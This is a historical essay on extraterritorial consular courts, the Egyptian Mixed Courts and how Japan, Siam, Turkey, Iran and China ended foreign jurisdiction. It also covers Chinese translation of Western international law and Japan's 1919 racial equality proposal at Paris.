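At the Paris negotiations of 1856, which admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law of Europe, its representative Ali Pasha asked the powers to end the capitulations. He objected to "a multiplicity of governments in the Government". The other delegates replied that the empire had to reform its courts first, and they promised a conference on the subject but never held it. In 1881 the Ottoman government declared the capitulations at an end. The foreign embassies rejected the declaration, arguing that the sultan could not cancel a treaty alone.

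Even a small state could hold the sultan to this. In July 1905 a bomb meant for him killed 26 people. A Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only its own consular court could try a Belgian. Kayaoglu records that the Ottoman government eventually released Joris.

### The Mixed Courts of Egypt

Egypt was legally part of the Ottoman Empire, so the capitulations applied there too. By the 1870s foreigners in Alexandria and Cairo lived under some seventeen consular jurisdictions, and consuls pressed their countrymen's claims directly on the Egyptian government, often for large sums. The Egyptian minister Nubar Pasha spent years persuading the powers to accept one court in place of many, and the Mixed Courts opened in 1876.

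Egypt's Mixed Courts were Egyptian by law, but foreigners held a majority on the bench. Three foreign judges and two Egyptians heard each case in the district courts, which sat in Cairo, Alexandria and eventually Mansura. The court of appeal at Alexandria had five foreign judges and three Egyptians. The Egyptian government appointed the foreign judges after consulting their home governments. The judges applied new codes modeled on French law and worked mostly in French.

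The Mixed Courts heard civil and commercial cases between Egyptians and foreigners, and between foreigners of different nationalities. Consuls kept most criminal cases and most disputes between their own nationals. A cotton merchant in Alexandria could therefore sue British, French and Greek debtors in one court under one code, which the silk merchant in Shanghai could not do. The judges expanded the courts' jurisdiction by treating any case that involved a foreign interest as mixed, so a company registered in Egypt could fall under it because it had foreign shareholders.

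Nubar got more predictable law, but Egypt lost some control over its own government. The Mixed Courts could rule against the state. In 1896, when Britain already occupied the country, they held that the Egyptian government had unlawfully paid for a campaign in the Sudan with £500,000 from a fund reserved for its foreign creditors. European lawyers wanted a civilized state to have independent courts that could rule against the government. Egypt had such courts, but foreign judges could always outvote the Egyptian ones.

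### Tariffs and the treaty powers

The treaties also reduced governments' income by keeping import duties low. After the Opium War, China agreed to duties of about 5 percent. The schedule mostly set a fixed sum for each quantity of goods, so the effective rate fell when prices rose. China could revise the schedule only with foreign consent. Japan accepted roughly the same rate in 1866. Siam had agreed to 3 percent in 1855. The Ottoman government needed the powers' agreement to raise its general rate from 8 to 11 percent, and got it only in 1907.

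A government in this position could not protect new industries with tariffs, as Germany and the United States were doing. It also could not easily raise money for the courts, schools and police that foreigners wanted to see before they would give up their privileges. Foreign residents escaped many local taxes because local officials could not take them to a local court.

Most-favored-nation clauses made these losses harder to reverse. In 1843 Britain obtained a clause entitling it to any privilege that China gave another country, but China got no such promise in return. Belgium claimed extraterritorial rights in China through a clause of this kind, without a separate treaty. By 1918 Peru, Mexico and Brazil also had extraterritorial rights there. To recover its jurisdiction, China had to persuade all of these governments, and each could point to the others as a reason to wait.

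### Why the powers gave up their courts

Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries in which Britain once had extraterritorial rights. In eleven of them, by his count, the rights ended because an outside power took control. France occupied Tunisia and Madagascar, for example, and Japan annexed Korea. The other foreign governments then gave up their courts because they accepted the new ruler's. Only five countries ended British extraterritoriality by negotiation: Japan in 1899, Turkey in 1923, Iran in 1928, Siam in 1937 and China in 1943.

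Kayaoglu argues that Western governments gave up their extraterritorial courts when a country had built a legal system that they recognized as law. He calls this process legal institutionalization, which consists of written codes, courts throughout the country and a hierarchy among them. The main alternative explanations are military power and nationalism. If power decided the matter, extraterritoriality should have ended when the host state became strong enough to resist Western pressure. If nationalism did, it should have ended when popular resistance made the privileges not worth keeping.

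Kayaoglu rejects an account based only on power, and his best evidence is where consular jurisdiction existed. Europeans in Uruguay demanded it in the mid-nineteenth century, in conditions much like those in Asia, and never got a full system of it. Belgium, Greece and Switzerland, which could not have imposed it by force, had it in the Ottoman Empire or China. He overstates the pattern when he says that Japan was the only non-Western state to claim such rights, since Persia had them in the Ottoman Empire and China claimed them in Korea from 1882. Still, the pattern follows the line between Western and non-Western states much more closely than the line between strong and weak ones.

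This evidence better explains who was subject to the system than why it ended. Madagascar's government issued a written legal code in 1881, but France annexed the country fifteen years later. Legal reform could help a country only if it stayed independent long enough for foreigners to accept the reforms. Among the countries that did, Kayaoglu's explanation works best for Japan and Siam.

**Japan.** According to Kimura's book review *British Extraterritoriality in Korea, 1884-1910*, Japanese schools teach that the country won back its sovereignty by defeating China and then Russia. The dates do not support this for the courts. Britain's treaty of 1894 came before the war with China, and the foreign courts closed five years before the war with Russia, though Britain made sure that Japan's new codes would be in force before the courts closed. Military strength may have helped Japan recover full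 control of its tariffs, which happened only in 1911, after both victories.

Nationalism in Japan affected the terms of treaty revision more than the outcome. In 1887 the foreign minister Inoue Kaoru was ready to let foreign judges sit in Japanese courts, an arrangement somewhat like Egypt's. He had to resign after critics accused him of conceding too much to the powers (Suzuki 2005, *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*). In 1889 Okuma Shigenobu, the next minister to attempt a compromise, lost a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him. Public anger delayed a settlement but may have improved it, since the treaty of 1894 did not provide for foreign judges.

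**Siam.** Siam ended extraterritoriality although it could not have defeated Britain or France, and its case is the strongest evidence that a country did not need an army to do so. The government hired European and American legal advisers, reorganized its courts and began to write codes. The powers gave up their jurisdiction in stages, and several kept a right to remove cases from Siamese courts until some years after the codes were complete. Siam finished the codes in 1935 and signed new treaties in 1937 that ended the remaining privileges. It had also given up territory in exchange for jurisdiction over more of the French and British subjects in the country, ceding provinces in what is now Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

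**Turkey.** The order of events goes against Kayaoglu's argument. The Ottoman government had adopted commercial and criminal codes on European lines by the 1850s and created an appeal court in 1874, but the powers still refused to give up their courts. On the eve of the First World War, the government offered to support the Allies or stay neutral if they would give them up, and they again did not agree. Germany gave up its rights in 1917 to reward an ally, and Soviet Russia did the same with its own in 1921.

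At the Lausanne peace conference, which opened in November 1922, the Allies asked for foreign judges in cases involving foreigners. The president of the commission on foreigners said that Turkish justice "has not yet been able to give proof of its worth". The Turkish delegate, Ismet Pasha, walked out in February 1923. The Allies then settled for foreign legal advisers who would serve for a few years and would not act as judges, and the treaty of July 1923 abolished the capitulations completely.

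The military position had changed. Turkish forces under Mustafa Kemal had just defeated Greece, which had British support, and the Allies had sent most of their armies home. Tait Slys finds this explanation convincing but incomplete, and concludes that Turkey's legal progress and its promise of more reform were probably decisive. That seems doubtful, because the Allies were still complaining about Turkish justice a few months before they signed. Turkey closed its religious courts in 1924 and adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's in 1926, after the foreign courts had gone. At most, the Allies accepted a victorious government's promise of the legal system that Kayaoglu's explanation requires.

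Iran fits both accounts. Its government denounced the capitulations in 1927. They lapsed in May 1928, the same month parliament passed the first part of a civil code.

Egypt had codes based on French law from 1876, and from 1883 it also had national courts that applied similar codes to its own people. If European-style law had been enough to end extraterritoriality, Egypt should have been among the first states to escape it. Kayaoglu's table puts the end of British extraterritoriality there in 1914, when Britain declared a protectorate, but the wider system outlived the protectorate. It began to end only after 1936, when Britain, anxious about its position on the Nile after Italy conquered Ethiopia, signed an alliance with Egypt. At Montreux in 1937 the powers abolished the capitulations, ended most consular jurisdiction at once and kept the Mixed Courts for another twelve years, until October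 1949.

**China.** In a treaty of 1902 Britain promised to give up its jurisdiction over British subjects there once it was satisfied with China's laws and the way officials administered them. Britain would thus decide when China had done enough to end Britain's own privilege. In 1904 the Qing government set up a commission to rewrite the law, and it also banned torture to get confessions. But most people went on settling disputes by custom, and the dynasty fell before the reforms had spread far.

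At Paris in 1919, the Chinese republic asked for consular jurisdiction to end by 1924 and promised to finish its codes and build modern courts by then. The leaders of the conference referred the request to the League of Nations. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the powers instead agreed to send a commission to examine China's courts.

The commission met in Beijing in 1926, with members from thirteen countries, including China. It held 21 sessions and sent a committee around the country to visit courts and prisons. It found that China's parliament had properly enacted few of the laws in force, and that the country had no civil or commercial code and no bankruptcy or patent law. It also found too few modern courts and poor prisons. The commission proposed changes to reduce abuses in the foreign courts, but it advised the powers to keep their jurisdiction until China had carried out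 substantial reforms. The Chinese commissioner, Wang Chonghui, signed the report with the reservation that he did not necessarily approve its account of the facts.

Foreigners in the 1840s had objected to cruel punishments, but the commissioners objected mainly to China's weak central government. They had a point, since rival generals controlled much of the country in 1926 and could ignore the country's judges. But they also measured China against an ideal. Many of them were lawyers trained in Western universities, and they did not ask whether a consul without legal training met the same standard.

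Nationalist protest made foreign privileges in China harder to defend. In May 1925 police under British command in Shanghai's International Settlement shot Chinese demonstrators, and strikes and boycotts of British goods followed. Foreign consuls had taken control of the Shanghai Mixed Court during the revolution of 1911. The provincial government took it back at the start of 1927, after talks in 1926 that are covered in American diplomatic papers published by the Office of the Historian.

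The Nationalist government that came to power in 1928 did most of what the commission had asked. By 1931 it had issued new civil, criminal and procedural codes. A Chinese scholar whom Tait Slys cites calculated that 95 percent of the civil code's provisions came from German or Swiss law. The justice ministry counted 139 modern courts in 1926 and 406 in 1937. In a 1929 note to Washington, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle 1936* (1936), the government protested that judging China's courts by the 1926 report was "doing no justice" to its policy.

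The Nationalist government then declared extraterritoriality abolished from the beginning of 1930. The powers rejected the declaration but went on negotiating. By the summer of 1931, British and Chinese diplomats had drafted a treaty that would have ended most of the system, with an exception for Shanghai. The talks stopped when Japan invaded Manchuria that September. The draft treaty is the best evidence for Kayaoglu's argument in the Chinese case, although the powers were also responding to boycotts and to a government that threatened to act alone.

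Britain and the United States finally gave up their extraterritorial rights in China in treaties signed on January 11, 1943, when China was weaker than it had been in 1931. Japan occupied most of the treaty ports, so the consular courts there had already stopped working. The Allies wanted to keep China in the war and to strengthen the Nationalists against the Communists. They were also competing with Japan, which two days earlier had promised to give up its own privileges to the Chinese government it had installed in Nanjing. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, had by then called extraterritoriality "an anomaly" under modern international law.

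## What did China learn by translating the law that excluded it?

Chinese diplomats had made much the same argument some sixty years before Hull. Zeng Jize, who became minister to Britain and France in 1878, argued against the treaties by pointing out that the West's own practice exempted only foreign diplomats, not ordinary foreigners, from local law. Chinese officials had first looked into Western international law in 1839, and in 1864 their government paid for a translation of a whole textbook on it.

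### A few pages of Vattel

In July 1839 Lin Zexu, the imperial commissioner who had come to Canton to stop the opium trade, asked for a translation of passages from Vattel's *Law of Nations*. His assistant Yuan Dehui and Peter Parker, an American missionary doctor, produced a few pages. *Universal Prosperity*, by the legal historian Ryan Mitchell, compares them with the English. Vattel had defined sovereignty as the right to command in the whole country. The Chinese version had no word for sovereignty and instead described a state that controls the world and governs its countless people. But it did convey Vattel's practical points that foreigners had to obey the laws of the country they were in and that a state could keep out foreign goods.

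Historians disagree about whether the passages influenced Lin. In *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties*, Wang sees Vattel's influence in Lin's letter to Queen Victoria, which argued that an Englishman in China should obey Chinese law, just as a foreigner trading in England had to obey English law. Mitchell finds no clear effect, because Lin had already destroyed the British opium when he asked for the translation.

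Lin had a strong case under Vattel's rules, and British supporters of war had to answer it. Some argued that a government could ban a trade but still had to respect foreigners' property, including their opium. Others argued that international law protected only commercial states that recognized its general principles, in which case Lin's knowledge of Vattel made no difference.

### Why Prince Gong paid for a book he distrusted

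W. A. P. Martin, a Presbyterian missionary from Indiana who had arrived in Hong Kong in 1850, was the first to translate a full textbook of international law into Chinese. He was an unlikely choice for the Qing government because he thought Britain had fought the Opium War for a just cause, and in 1857 he had urged a former American minister to China to support recognition of the Taiping rebels. He considered translating Vattel but decided that Vattel was as outdated as Ptolemy's astronomy, so he chose Wheaton's *Elements of International Law*. He told his mission that the book might bring a government he considered atheistic to recognize God and eternal justice.

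Prince Gong's foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, wanted a guide to the rules that foreign ministers kept quoting. In 1863 one of its leading members, Wenxiang, asked the American minister, Anson Burlingame, to recommend a book. Burlingame suggested Wheaton and introduced Martin, who had already begun translating it. The office assigned four scholars to improve the Chinese in Martin's translation, and Dong Xun, another of its ministers, wrote a preface.

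Prince Gong reported on the translation to the throne in August 1864. He found the text confusing and thought many of its rules did not fit China's institutions, though a few might help in controlling foreign consuls. He suspected that Martin wanted to show that foreign countries had laws too, and to win fame in China like the Jesuit Matteo Ricci. He feared that foreigners would use the translation to demand that China follow its rules. His office told Martin that China had its own laws, and that foreigners had translated the Qing code without China ever asking them to obey it.

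He nevertheless asked for 500 taels of silver to print the book. According to Wang, the government distributed 300 copies to officials. Prince Gong meant to send one to each treaty port, where local officials dealt with consuls. Some foreigners were uneasy for the opposite reason. In his memoirs, Martin recalled that the French chargé d'affaires wanted somebody to stop him, fearing that a China that knew European law would cause endless trouble.

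### Translating "rights" and "sovereignty"

Martin called the book *Wanguo gongfa*. The Chinese word *gong* can mean "public" or "fair", so readers could read the title as either the public law or the just law of all nations. For other terms, Martin adapted older Chinese words.

| Wheaton's term | Martin's Chinese | What the Chinese suggested |
|---|---|---|
| International law | *wanguo gongfa* | Public, or just, law of the ten thousand nations |
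| Right | *quan*, sometimes *quanli* | Power or authority; *li* adds profit or interest |
| Sovereignty | *zhuquan* | The power of a ruler or master |
| Natural law | *xingfa* | The law of human nature |

Martin had the most trouble translating "right." In the preface to the 1877 translation of a textbook by the American Theodore Woolsey, he asked readers to be patient with *quan*, explaining that it meant both the power someone held over others and the share that principle assigned to each person. Lydia Liu argues in *The Clash of Empires* (2004) that the term's overtones of power and profit brought out something the English word concealed, since Europeans in China had used warships to assert their "rights" to trade. But a word's origins do not establish how readers understood it, and Chinese diplomats' own complaints are better evidence for Liu's view.

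Before Martin, the Prussian missionary Karl Gützlaff had tried a longer phrase for sovereignty. In his Chinese magazine in 1838, he used "the power of self-rule" for the authority of the British Parliament. Qing officials began to use Martin's term, *zhuquan*, in its modern sense only in the 1870s to 1890s, while they were competing with foreign empires over China's loosely governed borderlands.

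Martin also made international law sound more universal than Wheaton had. He wrote in an English preface that the Chinese would readily accept its principles, because they already believed that rulers answered to a higher power whose law was written on the human heart. In *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Lai points to Martin's use of Neo-Confucian terms such as *li* (principle), *xing* (nature) and *qing* (feeling), which could lead a Chinese reader to think the law of nations was as fixed as the order of nature. Lai says that Martin turned a positivist book into a natural-law one. This slightly overstates the change, since Wheaton's own definition of international law included reason and justice.

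The change is clearest in the passage on China. Wheaton had written that European and American powers had compelled China to abandon its "anti-commercial and anti-social principles". In Martin's version, China had simply relaxed its old prohibitions and now dealt with other countries as equals. But Martin kept Wheaton's view that the law was largely limited to Christian peoples, so an attentive official could learn from the book that China was not fully included.

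Lai thinks the translation misled a generation of officials into expecting a just world order and missing how much Europeans cared about "civilization". Few officials read foreign languages, so until 1894 most depended on Martin's translations, which were also the only international law textbooks at the Tongwen Guan, the government's language school. Yin (2016), in *Heavenly principles*, puts less weight on the translator and describes the conflict as one between two systems of legal thought, as well as a struggle for power.

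Japanese readers also began with Martin's Chinese version, and until the early 1870s they understood international law much as Chinese readers did. But in 1862 the shogun's government had sent fifteen students to the Netherlands, where some studied international law with a professor at Leiden, and in the 1870s Japan's leaders went to hear European statesmen. Martin's tone probably mattered less than China's lack of other sources.

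### The Danish ships of 1864

The Zongli Yamen used Wheaton before the Chinese translation was in print. In the spring of 1864 Prussia was at war with Denmark. The new Prussian minister to China, Guido von Rehfues, arrived off Dagu, on the coast near Tianjin, in the warship *Gazelle*, and seized three Danish merchant ships there.

Under the rules in Wheaton's book, a state at war could not capture ships in a neutral country's waters. The Zongli Yamen protested that Rehfues had taken the ships in waters under China's control, and that a foreigner who did so was taking away China's *quan*. Prince Gong refused to receive him as minister until he settled the matter. Rehfues released two of the ships and paid $1,500 in compensation for the third, as the historian Immanuel Hsü recounts in his 1960 study of China's entry into the family of nations. Prince Gong told the throne that his office had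 used the book without mentioning it, and that Rehfues had admitted his mistake. In the same report, he asked for the printing money.

The law helped, but China's position also suited other governments. On March 8, 1864, Burlingame had written to Prince Gong about the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship that was attacking American merchant ships. According to DocsTeach's *Letter from US Minister Burlingame to Chinese Foreign Minister*, Prince Gong agreed to keep it and other Confederate ships out of Chinese waters. In *Mr. Burlingame to Mr. Seward*, Burlingame told Washington that the other treaty powers had received this with "great satisfaction".

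In protesting one of the *Gazelle*'s captures, the Danish side also relied on China's status as a state with rights under international law. The captured ship, the *Chin Chin*, was a schooner under the Danish flag. In a protest reproduced by HKinTexts, a collection of Hong Kong documents, the Danish consul objected that the ship was under charter to a subject of the emperor of China, "a Neutral Power".

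Rehfues also had little reason to hold out, because he needed the Zongli Yamen to receive him and three merchant ships in the Gulf of Zhili would not affect the outcome of the war in Denmark. The case shows that China could use the law successfully when doing so did not conflict with European interests.

### Why the rules gave so little protection

Wheaton's book was much less useful against the treaties, although it helped Chinese officials see what was unusual about them. Before 1860, the court was fairly relaxed about foreign jurisdiction. Kiyeng, who negotiated several of the early treaties, defended consular courts as a way for Chinese officials to avoid judging "foreign nuisances". In 1851, when Russia asked for similar rights in Xinjiang, the Xianfeng emperor approved most of the request and remarked that China need not handle such cases. He was not under military pressure at the time,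 so his indifference is more likely to have been sincere.

By the late 1870s, Chinese diplomats had begun to compare the treaties with what Western states did at home. Guo Songtao, the first Chinese minister in London, noticed that China charged one low rate on all foreign goods, while Britain, France and the United States set different rates for different goods, some as high as 100 percent. In 1878 the Zongli Yamen defended its record in a *Circular Letter on the Unequal Treaties*. It claimed that China had always kept to the treaties in its dealings with foreign powers, and that most foreign complaints arose from accidents to individuals or disputes over taxes. It added that attacks on foreigners could happen in any country.

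European governments could reply to these arguments that China had signed away control of its tariff and jurisdiction over foreigners, and that the law Wheaton described upheld treaties even when a victor had imposed them. China could appeal to the law on neutral waters because it had never given up its rights under that law.

Chinese officials also gave Europeans a reason to say that China had not accepted the law. In 1874 Japan sent troops to Taiwan, where aboriginal people had killed shipwrecked sailors from the Ryukyu Islands. The Japanese envoy, Okubo Toshimichi, argued that under international law China had no sovereignty over a part of the island that it did not govern. The Zongli Yamen refused to discuss *Wanguo gongfa*, saying that Western countries had recently compiled the book and that it contained nothing about the Qing, although the Yamen had used it against Prussia ten years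 earlier. Japan withdrew its troops after China agreed to pay 500,000 taels.

Xue Fucheng, who became China's minister to Britain and France around 1890, thought replies like this had done lasting damage. In an 1892 essay on the harm of being outside international law, he wrote that senior officials used to tell foreigners that China did not wish to join their law, and that Westerners had then classed China as outside it and denied it the rights of the countries within. His explanation fits Hall's rule that a state had to accept international law as a whole, which Prince Gong had taken care not to do.

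But Xue probably gave China's manners too much weight. *China's Entry into International Society* (1991) records that in 1878 Guo Songtao was invited to a meeting of the Association for the Reform and Codification of the Law of Nations, where he spoke of improving the law "for the benefit of all governments and peoples". He explained that China had not fully subscribed to its rules because of its different cultural and political background. Within three years China also had legations in six other countries. Oppenheim still had doubts about China's membership.

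### What Chinese readers concluded

Xue never gave up on international law. He believed that all states relied on it to settle their differences, and that small and weak ones needed it to survive. The merchant and reformer Zheng Guanying wrote around 1880 that China should stop regarding itself as the center of the world and count itself as one state among many, so that it could share in the law. He later decided that the law could govern relations between states of equal power but might not work between unequal ones.

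Zeng Jize, the diplomat who had objected to the immunity of ordinary foreigners, was harsher and called international law "empty principles". He wrote that weak nations used it to protect themselves and strong nations often broke it. He predicted that Western governments would quote it at others one day and explain it away the next, whenever they saw a chance to exploit China.

In April 1891 Cui Guoyin, China's minister in Washington, wrote in his journal that international law was "reasonable but unreliable". He had good reason to think so. In 1880 the United States had promised by treaty not to impose a complete ban on Chinese laborers coming to the country, and to let those already there come and go freely. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese laborers who had left, even for a visit home, from returning. The Supreme Court upheld the act the next year, while acknowledging that it broke the treaty.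 China kept a legation in Washington and protested through the proper channels, but it had no remedy.

This evidence counts against Lai's view that natural-law language kept Chinese officials from understanding international politics. Zeng and Cui understood it well, but they wrote mainly about power and gave less attention to the claim that China was not civilized enough, a claim Japanese lawyers were learning to use.

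In 1901 a writer in the Chinese journal *Waijiaobao* objected to the common complaint that the law had failed China. He compared the law to warships and fortresses, which are not to blame when a commander who cannot use them loses a battle. On this view China's problem was a shortage of skilled lawyers. The Danish case gives his argument some support, but skill could not have helped Cui against an act of Congress that American judges had agreed to enforce.

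### How much China gained by using the law selectively

Some historians object to telling this story as one of exclusion alone. *China and international law* (d'Aspremont and Zhang, 2021) finds that scholars writing in both English and Chinese usually describe the West as imposing international law on China. Chinese textbooks stress a double standard, in which Western states applied the law among themselves but used unequal treaties with China. Some English-language writers add that the treaties also suited the Qing view of the world. On this reading, a most-favored-nation clause resembled an emperor's equal benevolence to all foreigners, and the dynasty did not want to recognize Western states as its equals. This interpretation of the early treaties fits Kiyeng's and Xianfeng's remarks, but not the views of the diplomats of the 1870s, who had compared those treaties with Western practice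 and objected to them.

Rune Svarverud, in a 2007 book on international law in late imperial China, treats the Chinese as active interpreters who entered a Western-dominated order partly on their own terms. Arnulf Becker Lorca argues more broadly that international law became universal in the nineteenth century because lawyers outside the West took it over and reinterpreted it to include their own states (summarized in Legal History Blog's *Nineteenth-Century International Law*, 2011). Mitchell told Goldman in an interview that seeing China as a participant in the compromises behind international law gives a more realistic picture of that law.

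China tried to use international law to secure its claim over Korea, with limited success. Ma Jianzhong, who had studied international law in France, helped draft the 1882 treaty between Korea and the United States for the powerful official Li Hongzhang. Li wanted the treaty to state that Korea was a dependency of China, which would have put an old tributary relationship into terms that Western governments recognized. The American negotiator refused. The Korean king instead sent the American president a separate letter describing his country as China's dependency, but Washington went on to treat Korea as independent.

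Chinese scholars gradually took over the translation. Wang traces the change from Martin's project, through joint translations by foreigners and Chinese, to books that Chinese writers compiled themselves. In 1898 a study group on international law met in Changsha, Hunan, for about five months. Its bylaws directed members to go through China's treaties, identify their major and minor flaws, and work out what to renegotiate.

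## What happened when a state that had met the standard asked for racial equality?

Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902, had defeated Russia, and since 1911 had been free of foreign courts and treaty limits on its tariffs. When the victors of the First World War met in Paris in January 1919, Japan attended as one of five great powers, and the only non-Western one. In February its delegates asked the conference to include a promise of equal treatment regardless of race in the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations.

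### Japan's standing at Paris

Japan had two of the nineteen seats on the commission that drafted the Covenant, as many as the United States, the British Empire, France or Italy. Nine smaller states had one each. Japan also expected to keep the Pacific islands north of the equator and the rights in the Chinese province of Shandong that it had taken from Germany in 1914. Britain, France, Italy and Russia had promised in 1917 to support these claims.

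Japanese citizens abroad had a weaker position. Australia had used a law of 1901 to keep out Asian immigrants, and in 1913 California barred Japanese immigrants from buying farmland. Japan's place among the great powers was also less secure than the seating suggested. On March 24 the American, British, French and Italian leaders began meeting without Japan as the Council of Four. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, said they were studying "purely European questions" and would invite the Japanese when a subject concerned them. *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (Shimazu, 1995) found that Japan's military representatives privately told Tokyo that this proved Japan was not really a great power.

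### The February version

Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi, who negotiated for Japan, had both dealt with the California dispute, Makino as foreign minister and Chinda as ambassador in Washington. In early February they showed drafts to Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's adviser. Wilson was willing to sponsor one that promised equal treatment, "as far as practicable", to foreigners already in a member's territory. Japan's legal advisers decided this wording had no legal meaning.

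On February 13 Makino presented a stronger text, with neither of the limits in Wilson's draft, as an addition to Article 21, on religious freedom. Members would agree to give one another's nationals "equal and just treatment in every respect" as soon as possible, without distinction "either in law or in fact, on account of their race or nationality". Chinda had told House that he did not expect the commission to adopt the text, but that it would serve as an explanation to the Japanese public.

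Makino defended the proposal cautiously, saying he was not asking for immediate equality. Robert Cecil, who spoke for the British Empire, answered that the subject had already caused serious problems within the empire and that the commission should postpone it. The Greek and French delegates thought race and religion were too difficult to settle together. The majority preferred to drop the whole article, so the Covenant lost its clause on religious freedom as well.

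### Hughes and the softened version

Tokyo told its delegates to try again and to stress that they wanted the principle accepted rather than any immediate change in practice. House suggested moving the clause to the preamble, where it would state an aim of the League without binding anyone to a particular rule.

Most of the remaining opposition came from the Dominions, the self-governing parts of the British Empire, which controlled their own immigration. On March 25 their leaders met Makino and Chinda. The Dominion leaders disliked the word "equality" because it would also apply to Chinese and Indians, the main targets of their immigration restrictions. The Canadian prime minister, Robert Borden, proposed endorsing equality between nations and "just treatment" of their nationals. Everyone accepted this except the Australian prime minister, William Hughes, who walked out.

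Hughes refused partly because he was facing an election and Australian voters strongly supported the policy of keeping out non-white immigrants. Australia also feared Japan's military strength in the Pacific. He threatened to make an inflammatory speech at the full conference and to refuse to sign the Covenant. The South African leader Louis Botha told Makino in confidence, "I think he is mad". But the British government would not overrule a Dominion on immigration, even to help an ally, so Hughes's objection became the position of the whole empire.

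At the end of March, the South African general Jan Smuts reported that Hughes might accept a text that named immigration and naturalization as domestic matters. Makino and Chinda refused because they wanted the League to be able to discuss those subjects eventually. Their refusal convinced the Australians that Japan's real aim was free immigration.

### The meeting of April 11

Makino presented the second version at the commission's last meeting. It would have added to the preamble an endorsement of "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals", which was almost exactly Borden's compromise. It dropped the reference to race and replaced the February version's promise of equal treatment for foreigners with one of "just" treatment.

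Cecil argued that the words either were "vague and ineffective" or had practical significance and would let the League interfere in its members' domestic affairs. This was a fair objection to the drafting, but it was hard to reconcile with the consular courts that European governments had long kept in Japan and still kept in China. His argument was stronger on immigration, since governments generally claimed the right to decide whom to admit, than on laws like California's, which applied to people who already lived there.

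The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, said that since the question had come up, the commission had to accept the amendment. Léon Bourgeois of France called it "an indisputable principle of justice". Wellington Koo supported it for China, although China was fighting Japan's claim to Shandong at the same conference. The Polish delegate, Roman Dmowski, sympathized but thought a preamble should not contain a principle that no article developed.

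Wilson, who was chairing, asked the Japanese to drop the matter, saying he wanted to "quiet discussion that raises national differences and racial prejudices". The Japanese insisted on a vote.

| Position | Delegations | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | Japan, France and Italy (two each); Brazil, China, Czechoslovakia, Greece and Serbia (one each) | 11 |
| No vote recorded | United States (two); British Empire, Poland, Portugal and Romania (one each) | 6 |
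| Absent | British Empire (Smuts) and Belgium (one each) | 2 |

Eleven of the seventeen members present supported the amendment, a majority even of the full commission of nineteen. Nobody voted against it, because Wilson did not call for negative votes. He acknowledged the majority but ruled that the commission's decisions had to be unanimous, and that in this case "strong opposition had manifested itself".

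Makino and the French delegates objected that the commission had just chosen the League's seat by majority vote. According to *Peace Conference* (1919), a report in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, French papers that had supported Japan blamed Wilson for accepting a majority for Geneva but demanding unanimity for the Japanese amendment. Cecil had told the Japanese in February that a simple majority could not settle a question this important, so Wilson did not invent the rule on the spot, but he applied it inconsistently.

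### Wilson's reasons

Opponents of the League in the Senate used the Japanese proposal to attack Wilson, and West Coast politicians such as Senator James Phelan of California warned that it would let Japanese immigrants in freely. In March Japan's ambassador, Ishii Kikujiro, used a speech in New York to try to separate racial equality from immigration, but he drew attention to the connection instead. By the end of the month House was telling the Japanese that the United States would probably have to side with Britain.

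Shimazu argues that these pressures explain the American delegation's attitude better than they explain Wilson's ruling. In her account, Wilson cared most about creating the League and believed it could not work without Britain. Requiring unanimity let him give the British what they wanted without announcing that the United States opposed racial equality. Cecil was disappointed because the ruling left the British Empire looking like the only opponent.

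Wilson's later conduct supports her. On April 30 he agreed to give Japan the German rights in Shandong, although most of his advisers sided with China and he expected Americans to dislike the decision. He feared that Japan, having already lost on racial equality, would stay out of the League if it lost again. If domestic opinion had governed his choices, he would probably have refused.

Some American and Chinese delegates suspected that Japan had invented the equality proposal as a bargaining chip for Shandong. Shimazu rejects this because Japan already had the promises of 1917 and did not expect to need one. That is a good argument about the proposal's origin, but Japan may still have used the defeat afterward. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, told the Council of Four that Makino had explained to him, with "great delicacy but perfect clearness", how serious a second refusal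 would be. The Japanese delegates' telegram about the meeting did not mention this.

### What Japan wanted

Japan's motives are easier to judge from its instructions to its delegates than from the speeches in Paris. In late 1918 the government told the delegates to try to postpone the creation of a League. If that failed, they were to seek "suitable guarantees against the disadvantages to Japan" that might arise from racial prejudice. Shimazu concludes that Japan wanted to secure its own position in an organization that white powers would dominate, and never intended to establish a universal principle.

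The wording supports her view. Both versions covered only League members and their nationals. The February text would have covered a Japanese farmer in California, but not the United States' treatment of its own Black citizens or Japan's treatment of Koreans, whose country it had annexed in 1910. On March 1, 1919, between the two versions, Koreans began mass demonstrations for independence. Japanese police and soldiers killed hundreds of people by the Japanese government's count and several thousand by Korean estimates.

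Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European idea of civilization for practical purposes and turned it into a justification for ruling their neighbors. Before contact with Europe, Japanese rulers had already adapted the Chinese picture of a civilized center surrounded by lesser peoples and claimed superiority over Korea, a claim Korean governments never accepted. Shahabuddin does not claim that these ideas caused Japan's later empire, but they make it plausible that Japan objected more to its own place in the ranking than to ranking itself.

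Many people outside the government still read the proposal as a universal demand, and some called Japan the leader of the oppressed peoples. Japanese officials found this awkward. When a Liberian supporter approached Makino, Makino told him to see the French prime minister.

The protection of emigrants is more likely to have been the main motive. Li, a historian at Nankai University in China, puts it first, arguing that the exclusion of Japanese immigrants had hurt national feeling and damaged the status Japan had won. Shimazu agrees that the Foreign Ministry thought this way but finds that the government as a whole never adopted the aim. The negotiations suggest that by April the government and its delegates cared more about recognition of the principle than about a remedy for emigrants. In late March Makino and Chinda refused to give up the immigration question, but two weeks later they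 presented a text that would have given emigrants no enforceable rights. In Tokyo, the council that advised the government on foreign policy complained that the final version had no practical effect, although the government had told the delegates to concentrate on the principle.

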